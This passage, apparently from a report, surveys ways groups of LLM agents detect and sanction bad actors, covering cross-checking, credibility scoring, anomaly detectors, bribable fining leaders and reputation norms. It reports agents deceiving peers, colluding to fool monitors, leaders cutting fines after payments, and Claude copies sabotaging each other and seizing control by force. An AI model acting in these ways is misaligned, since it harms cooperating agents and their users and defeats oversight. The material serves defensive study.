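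Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so using better models may not stop observers from making the same errors. Observers are more likely to be independent if they have different evidence. In a fishery, for example, one observer could check reported catches while another checks how much fish each agent sells.

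A group can also test an observer without knowing the right answer by asking it, in separate questions, whether an agent broke a rule and whether the agent followed it. If the observer says yes to both, one of its answers is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs of opposite claims to prove that two models share errors. The test misses an observer whose answers are consistent but wrong.

### Cross-checking overlapping reports

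When agents report on things that others can't see, the group can catch false reports by making the agents' areas overlap.

1. Give each fact to several agents to report on.
2. Compare their reports. If two conflict, at least one is false, but it isn't yet clear which.
3. Look for a third report on the same fact, and count a strike against the agent that the other two contradict.
4. Give less weight to that agent's later reports, including those that nobody else can check.

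Anthropic tested whether Claude models do something like this without being told to. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, with some overlap, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. Newer models were generally better at discounting the liar's reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

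Cross-checking catches faulty scouts as well as lying ones, since it doesn't depend on why a report is false. But if three scouts report on a fact and two of them collude on the same lie, the honest scout gets the strike. Ensuring an honest majority on every fact would take five reports per fact if two scouts collude, and seven if three do. Anthropic's experiment had only one liar, so it didn't test how the models would handle two.

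The reports also have to be first-hand. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of LLM agents could piece together facts from local evidence, but one deceiver that held a key piece did serious damage. Honest agents repeated its false claim, and some kept doing so after the deceiver had left. If three agents repeat what a fourth told them, the group still has only one report. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence made groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but left them uncertain instead of correct.

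### Credibility scores

Credibility scores give more weight to agents with a good record. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at a score such as 0.5. The team answers a question, and a coordinator combines the members' answers with their scores in mind. A separate model then acts as judge. It rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Each agent's score is updated as

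new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × rating)

With a learning rate of 0.2, an agent's score drops from 0.5 to 0.45 if it supplied half of a completely wrong answer. Over many questions, agents that mislead the team lose influence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on teams of five in which three agents tried to mislead the others. On school-level maths problems, scores raised the accuracy of teams running Qwen2.5-7B from 65 to 75.5 percent, but a simple majority vote did even better. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating each agent's contribution, which are more likely in mathematical reasoning and sometimes gave misleading agents too much weight. The scores therefore depend heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a much weaker model cut the Qwen teams' accuracy by 54 percent.

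The method can catch an agent that gives bad answers but not one that leaves the work to others, a gap that matters in social dilemmas. Under the formula, an agent that contributes nothing keeps its score, whatever the team's rating. Two colluding agents can't raise each other's scores through praise, since the judge sets the scores, but they can earn high scores by giving good answers while little is at stake and mislead the team together later. In a weighted vote, two colluders with scores of 0.8 would outvote three honest agents with scores of 0.5. The experiment didn't test this strategy, because its bad actors were instructed to insert errors from the start.

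### Anomaly detection on the graph of messages

Anomaly detection looks for agents whose messages don't fit with the rest. It treats the group as a graph, with agents as points and a link wherever one agent can send messages to another. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind designed for attacks that nobody has seen before.

1. A language model turns each agent's message into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
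2. The program combines this vector with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole group.
3. In training, it sees only normal conversations. It adds random noise to some of the vectors to imitate attackers, and learns to separate them from the others.
4. In use, it scores each agent by how little it resembles the other agents on average.
5. It cuts the links of the agents with the highest scores.

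In groups of GPT-4o-mini agents connected through one central agent, BlindGuard reduced the success rate of an attack that planted false memories from 26 to 10 percent. In this setting, it scored a randomly chosen attacker higher than a randomly chosen normal agent 89 percent of the time. For attacks on maths problems in a tree-shaped group, it did so only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

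These tests made false accusations seem like a smaller problem than they are. Every test had exactly three attackers, and BlindGuard always flagged three agents. In a group with no attackers, the same rule would cut off three cooperators. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds a partial safeguard by marking the words that led to each flag, so someone can check whether the accusation makes sense.

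Colluders can hide from this kind of score by resembling each other. Suppose that in a group of seven, the similarity between any two honest agents is 0.9 and between an honest agent and a bad one 0.3. A lone bad actor then averages 0.3 with the rest of the group, while each honest agent averages 0.8. If two bad actors send identical messages, with a similarity of 1, each averages 0.42 and the honest agents average 0.7. With four such colluders, the honest agents have the lower average and look like the anomalies.

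### Correcting messages instead of removing agents

A group can also keep a suspect and correct what it says. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called STAR, which splits each message into sentences. A language model labels each sentence true or false, gives a confidence level, and writes corrections for those it labels false. STAR adds up the confidence levels for an agent's sentences labelled false, and if the total exceeds 0.3, the other agents receive a corrected message. STAR also leaves the suspect out of the final vote. Correcting the message matters because agents may copy what they can still read, as they did with rejected cheats in Vaid's experiments.

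Luo and colleagues tested several defences on teams of five with two attackers. The attackers either worked separately or coordinated, reading each other's messages to decide whether to back an ally's argument or add a new one. One defence, G-Safeguard, is a detector trained on labelled examples of attacks. The figures are the percentage of questions that teams answered correctly, averaged over three models and three question sets.

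| Defence | Attackers work separately | Attackers coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 30.3 |
| BlindGuard | 55.9 | 48.2 |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| STAR | 70.0 | 69.6 |

Coordination reduced BlindGuard's results by almost 8 points, partly because the attack itself was stronger. Coordination barely affected STAR, which checks each sentence against the knowledge stored in its checking model rather than against other agents' messages. G-Safeguard also held up, but in Miao and colleagues' tests it was worse than BlindGuard at detecting a type of attack it had not been trained on.

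Most of STAR's benefit came from the corrections. Against coordinated attackers, teams averaged 62.7 percent with corrections alone, compared with 42.5 percent when STAR only excluded suspects from the vote. This favors cooperators, because a mistaken correction harms them less than exclusion. But the threshold of 0.3 is so low that a single sentence can make an agent a suspect. Luo and colleagues report that STAR caught over 70 percent of attackers, but not how many honest agents it accused. The method also works only on claims that the checking model can judge, such as statements about history, so it can't tell whether an agent will keep a promise.

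### When the lone dissenter is right

Anthropic's second experiment gives a reason not to deal with missed lies by simply making agents more suspicious. Groups of four Claude agents discussed a decision and then voted. The decisions were hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and each fact that points to the right one is known to only one member. For example, everyone on a hiring panel might know a candidate's strengths, but only one member knows about a serious problem.

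Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 trials. Groups running other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had the information they needed but failed to use it. The results don't show whether, in a given failure, the member with the decisive fact didn't press it or the others dismissed it. Either way, agents that distrust anyone who disagrees with the majority would do worse.

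The scout experiment rewards doubting a source, and the hidden-profile task rewards listening to one, so Anthropic argues that no single level of suspicion suits both. An anomaly score like BlindGuard's illustrates the problem, since an honest agent with unusual information looks much like a lone attacker. The type of disagreement can distinguish the two cases. Two first-hand reports that contradict a scout are evidence against it. When only one panel member has seen something, its report is merely unconfirmed, and the group should try to check it before deciding how far to trust that member. Mythos 5's results on both tasks suggest that a model can be good at detecting lies and still listen to a dissenter.

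### Slow defection behind cooperative talk

A patient bad actor can avoid doing anything that looks bad enough to punish, and use messages to explain away smaller offenses. Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied how messages affect a game in which four agents each choose, every round, to harvest apples or clean up pollution. Cleaning earns nothing, but if too few agents clean, the apples stop growing. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 apples a round when the agents couldn't talk and 7.13 when they could. Each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested.

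Checking promises one at a time wouldn't reliably catch deceptive agents, because any broken promise might be a slip. Keeping a running count of broken promises works much better. In the two-player games, the deceptive agents intended to break 84 percent of their promises to cooperate. With a tenth of actions flipped at random, a partner would see an honest agent break about one promise in ten and a deceptive agent break nearly eight in ten.

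Gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose four agents share the 100-ton lake, where the safe catch is 12.5 tons each. Three keep to it, while the fourth takes 12.75 tons in the first month and a quarter of a ton more each month after that. An alarm that sounds when an agent takes a ton more than its average for the previous three months would never go off, and the agents would empty the lake in the seventh month. A running total of the fourth agent's excess over 12.5 tons would pass 2 tons in the fourth month, which began with 94.5 tons in the lake. An honest agent's random errors would tend to cancel out in this total.

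The running total works because the limit stays the same. But many agents have good reasons to change their behaviour as they learn, so a monitor needs a definition of normal behaviour. In *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found that a monitor with a fixed definition raises false alarms about honest learning, while one that keeps updating its definition eventually classifies gradual defection as normal. They suspect that no monitor can avoid both problems against every possible bad actor.

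## Choosing sanctions and who imposes them

A group that has identified a defector still has to make defection unprofitable or remove the defector. A sanction deters a self-interested agent if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from defecting

In the seven-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, an agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 15.4. Suppose the others can buy punishment tokens, each of which costs the buyer 1 token and takes 3 from the target. If they always catch a defector, six punishment tokens outweigh this gain, because they take 18. If they catch it half the time, they need eleven, which take 33 when the defector is caught and 16.5 on average.

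Punishing contributors by mistake weakens deterrence, because a self-interested agent has less to lose by defecting if it may also be punished for contributing. Suppose the group catches 90 percent of defections and punishes each with six tokens. A defector then loses 16.2 on average, which is enough to deter defection. But if the group also punishes 5 percent of contributions by mistake, a contributor loses 0.9 on average. Defecting then adds only 15.3 to an agent's expected loss, just under the gain from defecting, so the group needs a seventh token.

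Larger penalties can make up for poor detection only if the defector has enough to lose. If the group caught one defection in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 154 tokens, more than three times what a lone defector earns in a round. The group would have to be able to seize earlier earnings or detect defection more often.

### When to exclude instead of fining

A malicious agent is much harder to deter. If it values the others' losses as much as its own gains, withholding 20 tokens is worth 42.9 to it. Each punishment token takes 3 from it but also takes 1 from the punishers, which it counts as a gain, so its net loss is only 2. The group therefore needs 22 punishment tokens to deter it instead of six. If it values the others' losses three times as much as its own gains, no number of punishment tokens will deter it, because the punishers' losses fully offset its own.

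A fine paid to the other members would hurt such an agent more and waste nothing, although it would also give them a reason to make false accusations. But an attacker whose owner keeps refilling its account can pay any fine. The group has to exclude that attacker or limit what it can do, for example by capping how much it can take from a shared resource. The group also has to exclude or limit a faulty agent that can't correct itself, at least until someone repairs it.

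Exclusion works well in the seven-player game, and nobody has to buy punishment tokens. With one defector in the group, each contributor gets 27.4 tokens a round. After the group expels the defector, the remaining six get 32.0 each. The threat of expulsion also deters self-interested agents. An expelled agent keeps its 20 tokens a round but loses the 12 it would have gained from cooperation, so defecting once leaves it worse off on average if the chance of another round is above about 56 percent.

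In other settings, exclusion harms the group that imposes it. A team would lose access to a database if it expelled the only agent with that access, so it may tolerate a fair amount of defection from that agent. Fines are also easier to reverse than exclusion after a false accusation, since the group can refund them.

### Evidence from people

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2000 that people will pay to punish defectors in a repeated public goods game. As Henrich (2006) summarises the evidence, contributions fall almost to zero when people can't punish. When they can, a substantial fraction punish low contributors, and contributions rise until they are nearly full.

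In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 people play 30 rounds in sets of 12, with the same endowment and multiplier as in the seven-player game. Before each round, each participant chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. At first, 37 percent chose the group with sanctions. By the last round, 93 percent did, and they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other group.

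Sanctions were expensive at first. Before round 5, members of the sanctioning groups earned 36.7 tokens a round and the others 42.6. After it, they earned 47.1 and the others 41.4. A test of only a few rounds would have wrongly favoured the groups without sanctions.

The result has held up fairly well. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, published in 2023 by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, reports an exact replication with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, groups with sanctions did not earn significantly more than groups without them, and in Oxford only 64 percent of participants chose sanctions in the last round. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution against extending the result to other cultures or to different costs of punishing.

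### Who pays to punish

In the original experiment, only about 22 percent of the high contributors in sanctioning groups punished low contributors. The rest were second-order free riders, who cooperated but left punishment to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good, so cooperators who don't punish can exploit them. Punishing lowers a member's earnings, so if members copy whoever earns most, punishers become rarer, and eventually defectors again earn more than cooperators.

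One second-order free rider can undo the deterrent. If six members are each supposed to spend a token punishing a defector and one of them doesn't, the penalty falls from 18 to 15, which is less than the gain from defecting. Two defectors that agree not to punish each other have the same effect, unless another member spends more tokens.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy called a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. A member that saves its punishment token then risks losing 3, so saving it is no longer worthwhile. In Axelrod's simulations, players differed in how readily they defected and punished, and more successful strategies became more common. The norm against defecting survived with a metanorm but sometimes collapsed without one.

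This finding proved fragile. Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model for *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and could get the opposite results by running it longer or slightly changing some parameters. A later replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod. These mixed results are a reason to test metanorms in the group that will use them before relying on them. Metanorms also require members to notice who failed to punish, which is harder than noticing who failed to contribute.

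Metanorms raise the question of who punishes the members that don't enforce the metanorm. Henrich and Boyd argue that this problem shrinks with each level of punishment. When almost everyone cooperates, there are few defectors to punish, and even fewer members who have failed to punish one. Punishing is then such a small burden that a slight tendency to copy the majority can be enough to sustain it. But the argument depends on defectors being rare and responding to punishment. If a member defects every round despite being punished, the burden on those who punish it stays high.

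Members can also agree to punish together. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model of this by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles. In the seven-player game, each of the six players other than the defector could pledge a token on condition that the other five do the same. Anyone who withholds a token then cancels the whole sanction, so no one gives up a token for a penalty too small to work. However, a single ally of the defector can block the sanction by refusing to pledge. Requiring only five slightly larger pledges would prevent this, but it would let one member free ride.

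In a pooled scheme, members pay into a punishment fund before they know whether anyone will defect, so the group can see in every round who hasn't paid. Under peer punishment, second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish defectors, become visible only after someone defects. But a pooled scheme requires the group to keep money in the fund even when everyone cooperates, and someone has to control it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* still lists infrastructure for decentralised enforcement and ways to reduce the waste from sanctions among the work the foundation wants to fund.

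### Letting one agent set the fines

Giving one agent the power to fine removes the need to share the cost of punishing, but defectors may try to bribe that agent. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested this in 4,320 games. In each game, five LLM agents each received 10 points per round for 15 rounds, and one agent, the leader, could fine the others at no cost to itself. In some games, the others could also offer the leader money, and the leader could accept it and still fine them.

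Leaders running GPT-5.6 Luna gave smaller fines to free riders who had offered a payment. When told only to maximise their own earnings, leaders fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if no payment had been offered and 1.8 if one had. A member gained between 3 and 7 points by withholding its contribution, depending on the version of the game, so the higher fine would generally deter free riding but the lower one wouldn't. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first still gave smaller fines to free riders who had offered a payment, averaging 0.7 points compared with 2.3 for those who hadn't. Members chose whether to offer money, so their other behaviour may explain part of the difference in fines.

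Members of Claude Haiku 5.5 groups rarely offered payments, and leaders didn't reward those who did, but leaders often fined so heavily that the group lost much of what it had gained from cooperation. The seven-player game shows how this can happen. Six punishment tokens destroy 24 tokens, 6 from the punishers and 18 from the defector. A defector that starts contributing adds only 12 tokens a round to the group's total earnings, so it has to contribute for two rounds to make up for that loss. If the defector never changes, the group loses another 24 tokens each time it punishes.

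Baltaji and Varshney then added one programmed agent that contributed nothing and offered the leader a single point every round. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, this cut total earnings by 15 to 19 percent, depending on the leader's instructions. When everyone could see past contributions, offers and fines, the loss was 20 to 26 percent. With this disclosure, the other members could see that free riding went largely unpunished, but they had no way to replace the leader. Only Haiku groups without disclosure whose leaders put the group first kept the loss below what the missing contribution alone would have caused.

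A leader with the sole power to fine is a weak defence against a self-interested defector that can pay the leader. Banning such payments would remove the temptation, if the group can enforce the ban. A malicious leader could also do great damage. The group could instead fix the fines in advance and let the leader decide only whether a violation occurred.

### When sanctions hit cooperators

People sometimes punish those who contribute the most. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the same public goods game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, participants punished almost only low contributors. In others, including Muscat and Athens, they punished free riders about as harshly as people who gave as much as or more than the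 punisher.

With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the endowment, and were lower where people punished cooperators more. Punishing free riders was also less effective there. One reason may be that a free rider has little to gain by contributing more if contributors get punished too. Revenge seems to explain some of the punishment of cooperators. Participants never learned who had punished them, but those who had been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round, perhaps guessing that high contributors were responsible. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that punishment helps only when strong norms of cooperation accompany it.

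A malicious agent can use the power to punish to harm the other members. In one version of the seven-player game, each member gets 20 extra tokens to spend on sanctions. A malicious agent makes the others lose 27.4 tokens by withholding its contribution, and another 60 if it spends all its sanction tokens on punishing them. A designer can reduce this danger by requiring a second member to support a fine before it takes effect. That stops a lone attacker, but a colluding pair can still fine anyone, so the number of supporters required has to exceed the number of colluders expected.

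A norm may be harmful even when everyone punishes exactly as it requires. Boyd and Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Suppose a norm requires each member to destroy 5 tokens every round, and the others spend two punishment tokens on anyone who refuses, which takes 6 tokens from that member. Each member loses less by obeying, so all obey, though all would be better off without the norm. If members also punish those who don't enforce it, nobody benefits from being the first to stop. Henrich gives foot-binding as a real example of a harmful practice that sanctions can sustain.

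Competition between groups can eliminate some of these norms. In the 2006 experiment, participants changed groups after they saw that the other one earned more, and most newcomers to the sanctioning group immediately raised their contributions. Agents that can compare groups and leave may likewise abandon a group that wastes tokens. But competition won't eliminate a norm that harms only outsiders. A cartel that punishes price cuts earns more than its competitive rivals, so its members have no reason to leave.

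### Mistakes, forgiveness and graduated sanctions

Generous tit-for-tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, can end the retaliation that follows a mistake. If each player forgives a quarter of defections, they retaliate an average of three times before one of them forgives.

Too much generosity invites exploitation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 90 percent chance of another round, a selfish partner earns more by defecting every other round than by always cooperating once the strategy forgives more than about 26 percent of defections. Above 44 percent, constant defection also beats cooperation. These limits apply only to self-interested partners. A malicious one would exploit any generosity, so forgiveness needs to end when defections become too frequent to be mistakes.

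Ostrom found that communities in the long-lived commons she studied often used similarly graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences. In the seven-player game, members could count offences in blocks of ten rounds. They would spend one punishment token on an agent's first offence, six on its second, and expel it after the third. An agent that always defects would be expelled after three rounds.

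Suppose an honest agent fails to contribute in 5 percent of rounds because of technical errors. If the group expelled members for a first offence, the agent would have a 40 percent chance of being expelled within ten rounds. Under graduated sanctions, the chance is about 1 percent. It rises to 11 percent over 100 rounds, which is a reason to suspend agents and test them before expelling them. A self-interested agent can also exploit the scheme by withholding its tokens once per block and keeping 12.4 of the 15.4 it gains. Longer blocks would make this less frequent, but the group would expel more honest agents.

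Some LLM agents may also need a limit on how much of the past they see. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B agents answering without explicit reasoning cooperated in 99 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when they saw one past round, but in only 25 percent when they saw 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time at every length. Deleting old records removes evidence of genuine defectors as well as of mistakes, so it may be better to keep a full log for detecting bad actors and show agents only the part they need for their next decision.

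### Retaliation without a bad actor

Agents can start punishing each other even when none intends harm. In an experiment from August 2026, Anthropic asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own.

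Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. An episode could end in a truce that all three agents accepted, by force when one agent shut the others out, or in passivity when all but one gave up, though some episodes never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

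Some truces came only after serious damage. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent shut the others out, then later reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force faster. In many of the successful episodes, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, undid their sabotage and asked a human to step in. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but were likely to favour Rust.

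No penalty would have solved the original problem, because each agent was doing what its user had asked. Before retaliating, the agents needed to find out what the others had been told to do and get someone with the authority to choose between the instructions. A group could require both steps before imposing any sanction that is hard to reverse. A malicious agent could lie about its instructions to gain time, so the group would also have to limit what a suspect can do during the inquiry.

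### Rewards and punishments among LLM agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a version of the 2006 experiment to test whether LLM agents would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions, chose its contribution, and, if its group had sanctions, could spend up to 20 extra tokens on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The agents could see what others had done in the last five rounds, but not who had done it, and they couldn't talk to each other.

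Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. The last four columns show averages over all rounds.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Rounds spent in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
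| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

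People in the 2006 experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward, but every model used more rewards than punishments. GPT-4o never punished and earned the most. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards and earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed, although this result comes from a single run. A reward gives one agent exactly what another spends, while each token spent on punishment destroys 4 tokens.

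This doesn't show that rewards would protect a group against a bad actor. To outweigh the 15.4 that an agent gains by withholding its tokens, the others would have to give each contributor 16 reward tokens every round, or 112 for a full group of seven, whereas punishment uses no tokens while everyone contributes. Withholding a reward also does little to deter a malicious agent. The experiment had no planted defector, so although GPT-4o's copies cooperated with one another without punishment, we don't know how they would have responded to an agent that exploited them.

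Over time, contributions by the four models without reasoning training stayed high or rose, while those by o1-mini fell towards zero. The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort stuck to a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the game with o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B under other multipliers, endowments and punishment costs, and with a story about a community project. Llama kept contributing at least 85 percent of its tokens, and o1-mini contributed far less. They ran each of these checks once.

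### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

These results suggested that training a model to reason makes it less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models tested consistently cooperated less and did less to enforce norms. The weaker enforcement matters for resilience because a group of such models may have fewer punishers as well as more defectors.

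Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where agents could gossip about one another's conduct. They found that reasoning models responded more to incentives, cooperating when a good reputation would pay off later and defecting when it wouldn't, while ordinary chat models sometimes cooperated even when it didn't benefit them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly explain their own results by saying that reasoning models adapt quickly to the game's incentives. In their experiment, o1-mini spent 72 percent of its rounds in the group without sanctions, where contributing nothing paid best.

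Results from newer models give this view some support. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and found that they tended to give more weight to a partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. The difference between models with and without reasoning may also be shrinking, since the recent models in *CoopEval* consistently defected in one-off dilemmas whether or not they used reasoning.

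But incentives don't fully explain whether models cooperate. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the Claude models Fable and Opus both understood the payoffs perfectly, yet when cooperating went against their private interest, Fable cooperated in 98 percent of cases and Opus in 46 percent. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes models that withheld help even though they would have lost nothing by giving it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that a model's provider explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

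The earlier results are therefore good evidence that some reasoning models defect when nobody enforces cooperation, but weak evidence that reasoning itself makes models uncooperative. An agent that responds to incentives defects out of self-interest when sanctions are weak, but may contribute reliably when they are strong. It is also more likely to notice a loophole, such as a lightly punished first offence or a leader that takes payments. An agent that cooperates out of habit is safer when enforcement fails, but if it also avoids punishing, it leaves the burden of enforcement to others.

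## Building reputation and keeping identities fixed

Members usually have to spend something to fine a defector, but they save money by refusing to help it. If enough members refuse, defection is no longer profitable. But they can only do this if they know how a stranger has treated others and the stranger can't escape a bad reputation by changing its name.

### Why helping strangers can pay

Tit-for-tat works only when the same two players meet again. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps someone it may never meet again, because others will learn that it helped and help it in turn. The standard model is the donation game. In each round, agents meet in random pairs, and one of each pair, the donor, can give up c to provide the other, the recipient, with a larger benefit b. Everyone gains over time if everyone donates, but in any single round the donor does better by refusing.

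Zhu and colleagues work out when a selfish agent should donate. Suppose that agents take turns as donor and recipient, that no pair meets twice, and that everyone stops donating once anyone has publicly refused. The discount factor γ is what a point in the next round is worth now. An agent that donates whenever it is the donor can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses gives up nothing and receives nothing afterwards, so its total is 0. Donating is therefore at least as good when γ ≥ c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, γ must be at least 0.2. At γ = 0.5, donating gains 2 points in total, and at γ = 0.1 it loses half a point. If only the recipient learns what the donor did, no later partner can respond to it, so a selfish donor always refuses.

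Ending all cooperation over one refusal would let a single bad actor ruin the group. It is better to refuse only the defectors. Suppose that a share d of the agents always defect and that donors recognise and refuse them. Cooperators then receive less often, but they also save the cost of donating to defectors. By the same arithmetic, a selfish agent should still donate to cooperators if

1 − d ≥ c(1 − γ²) / (γ(b − γc))

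With the same cost and benefit and a γ of 0.5, cooperation is still worthwhile when two thirds of the agents are permanent defectors. With a γ of 0.3, the limit on the share of defectors falls to about 35 percent. These high thresholds depend on donors being able to refuse to help a defector without damaging their own reputations.

### How to judge a refusal

Image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, raises an agent's score when it donates and lowers it when it refuses. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains that donors who help only agents with high enough scores can keep out defectors if qb > c, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the cost to the donor. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, donors need to know the recipient's score more than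 a fifth of the time.

Image scoring penalizes cooperators for refusing to help defectors. Suppose A, which has always donated, must decide whether to donate to D, which has always refused to donate. If A refuses, its score falls. Another agent, B, may then refuse to help A because of that lower score, which lowers B's score too. If A is selfish, it will help D to protect its own score, and D will benefit despite its record. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this problem image scoring's Achilles heel.

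Zhu and colleagues' proof that gossip can sustain cooperation has the same gap. Under the rule it uses, recipients report every refusal, and donors refuse anyone who has been reported. A donor with a clean record would therefore do better to help a known defector, since refusing would be reported too. The condition γ ≥ c/b is still sufficient if the group ignores refusals to help known defectors.

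The economist Robert Sugden's idea of standing makes that exception. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, everyone starts in good standing, and a donor loses it by refusing to help a recipient in good standing. A donor that refuses a recipient who has lost good standing keeps its own, so A can refuse D and B will still help A.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then examined all the norms that judge a donor by its action and both agents' reputations, where each reputation is either good or bad. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of a rule for judging donors and a rule for choosing whom to help, eight sustained high cooperation despite occasional errors. In all of these "leading eight", helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, refusing one earns a bad reputation, and a good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good. They differ on points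 such as whether helping a bad recipient earns a good reputation.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compared four norms in a simulated population of 100 whose members copy successful strategies. Recipients of help gained five times what helpers gave up, and actions and judgements each went wrong 1 percent of the time. Under all four norms, helping a good recipient counts as good and refusing to help one counts as bad.

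| Norm | Helping a bad recipient is | Refusing a bad recipient is | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Stern judging and simple standing are two of the leading eight social norms. Shunning does worst because a donor that meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever it does.

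Reputation norms like standing deter self-interested defectors and limit what a malicious agent can take, since other agents won't help it once they know its record. They also let an agent that fails only occasionally regain good standing by helping a recipient in good standing.

### When agents disagree about who is good

The figures in the table assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* notes that Ohtsuki and Iwasa made this assumption too, and that the leading eight become less effective when agents judge for themselves from unreliable information.

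Disagreements can spread. Suppose B saw D refuse to help a good recipient, but C didn't see it. If A then refuses to help D, B will consider this justified, but C will think A has wronged a good agent, so they will disagree about A as well as D. If the agents use stern judging, which counts helping a bad recipient as bad, C will then think worse of B for helping A.

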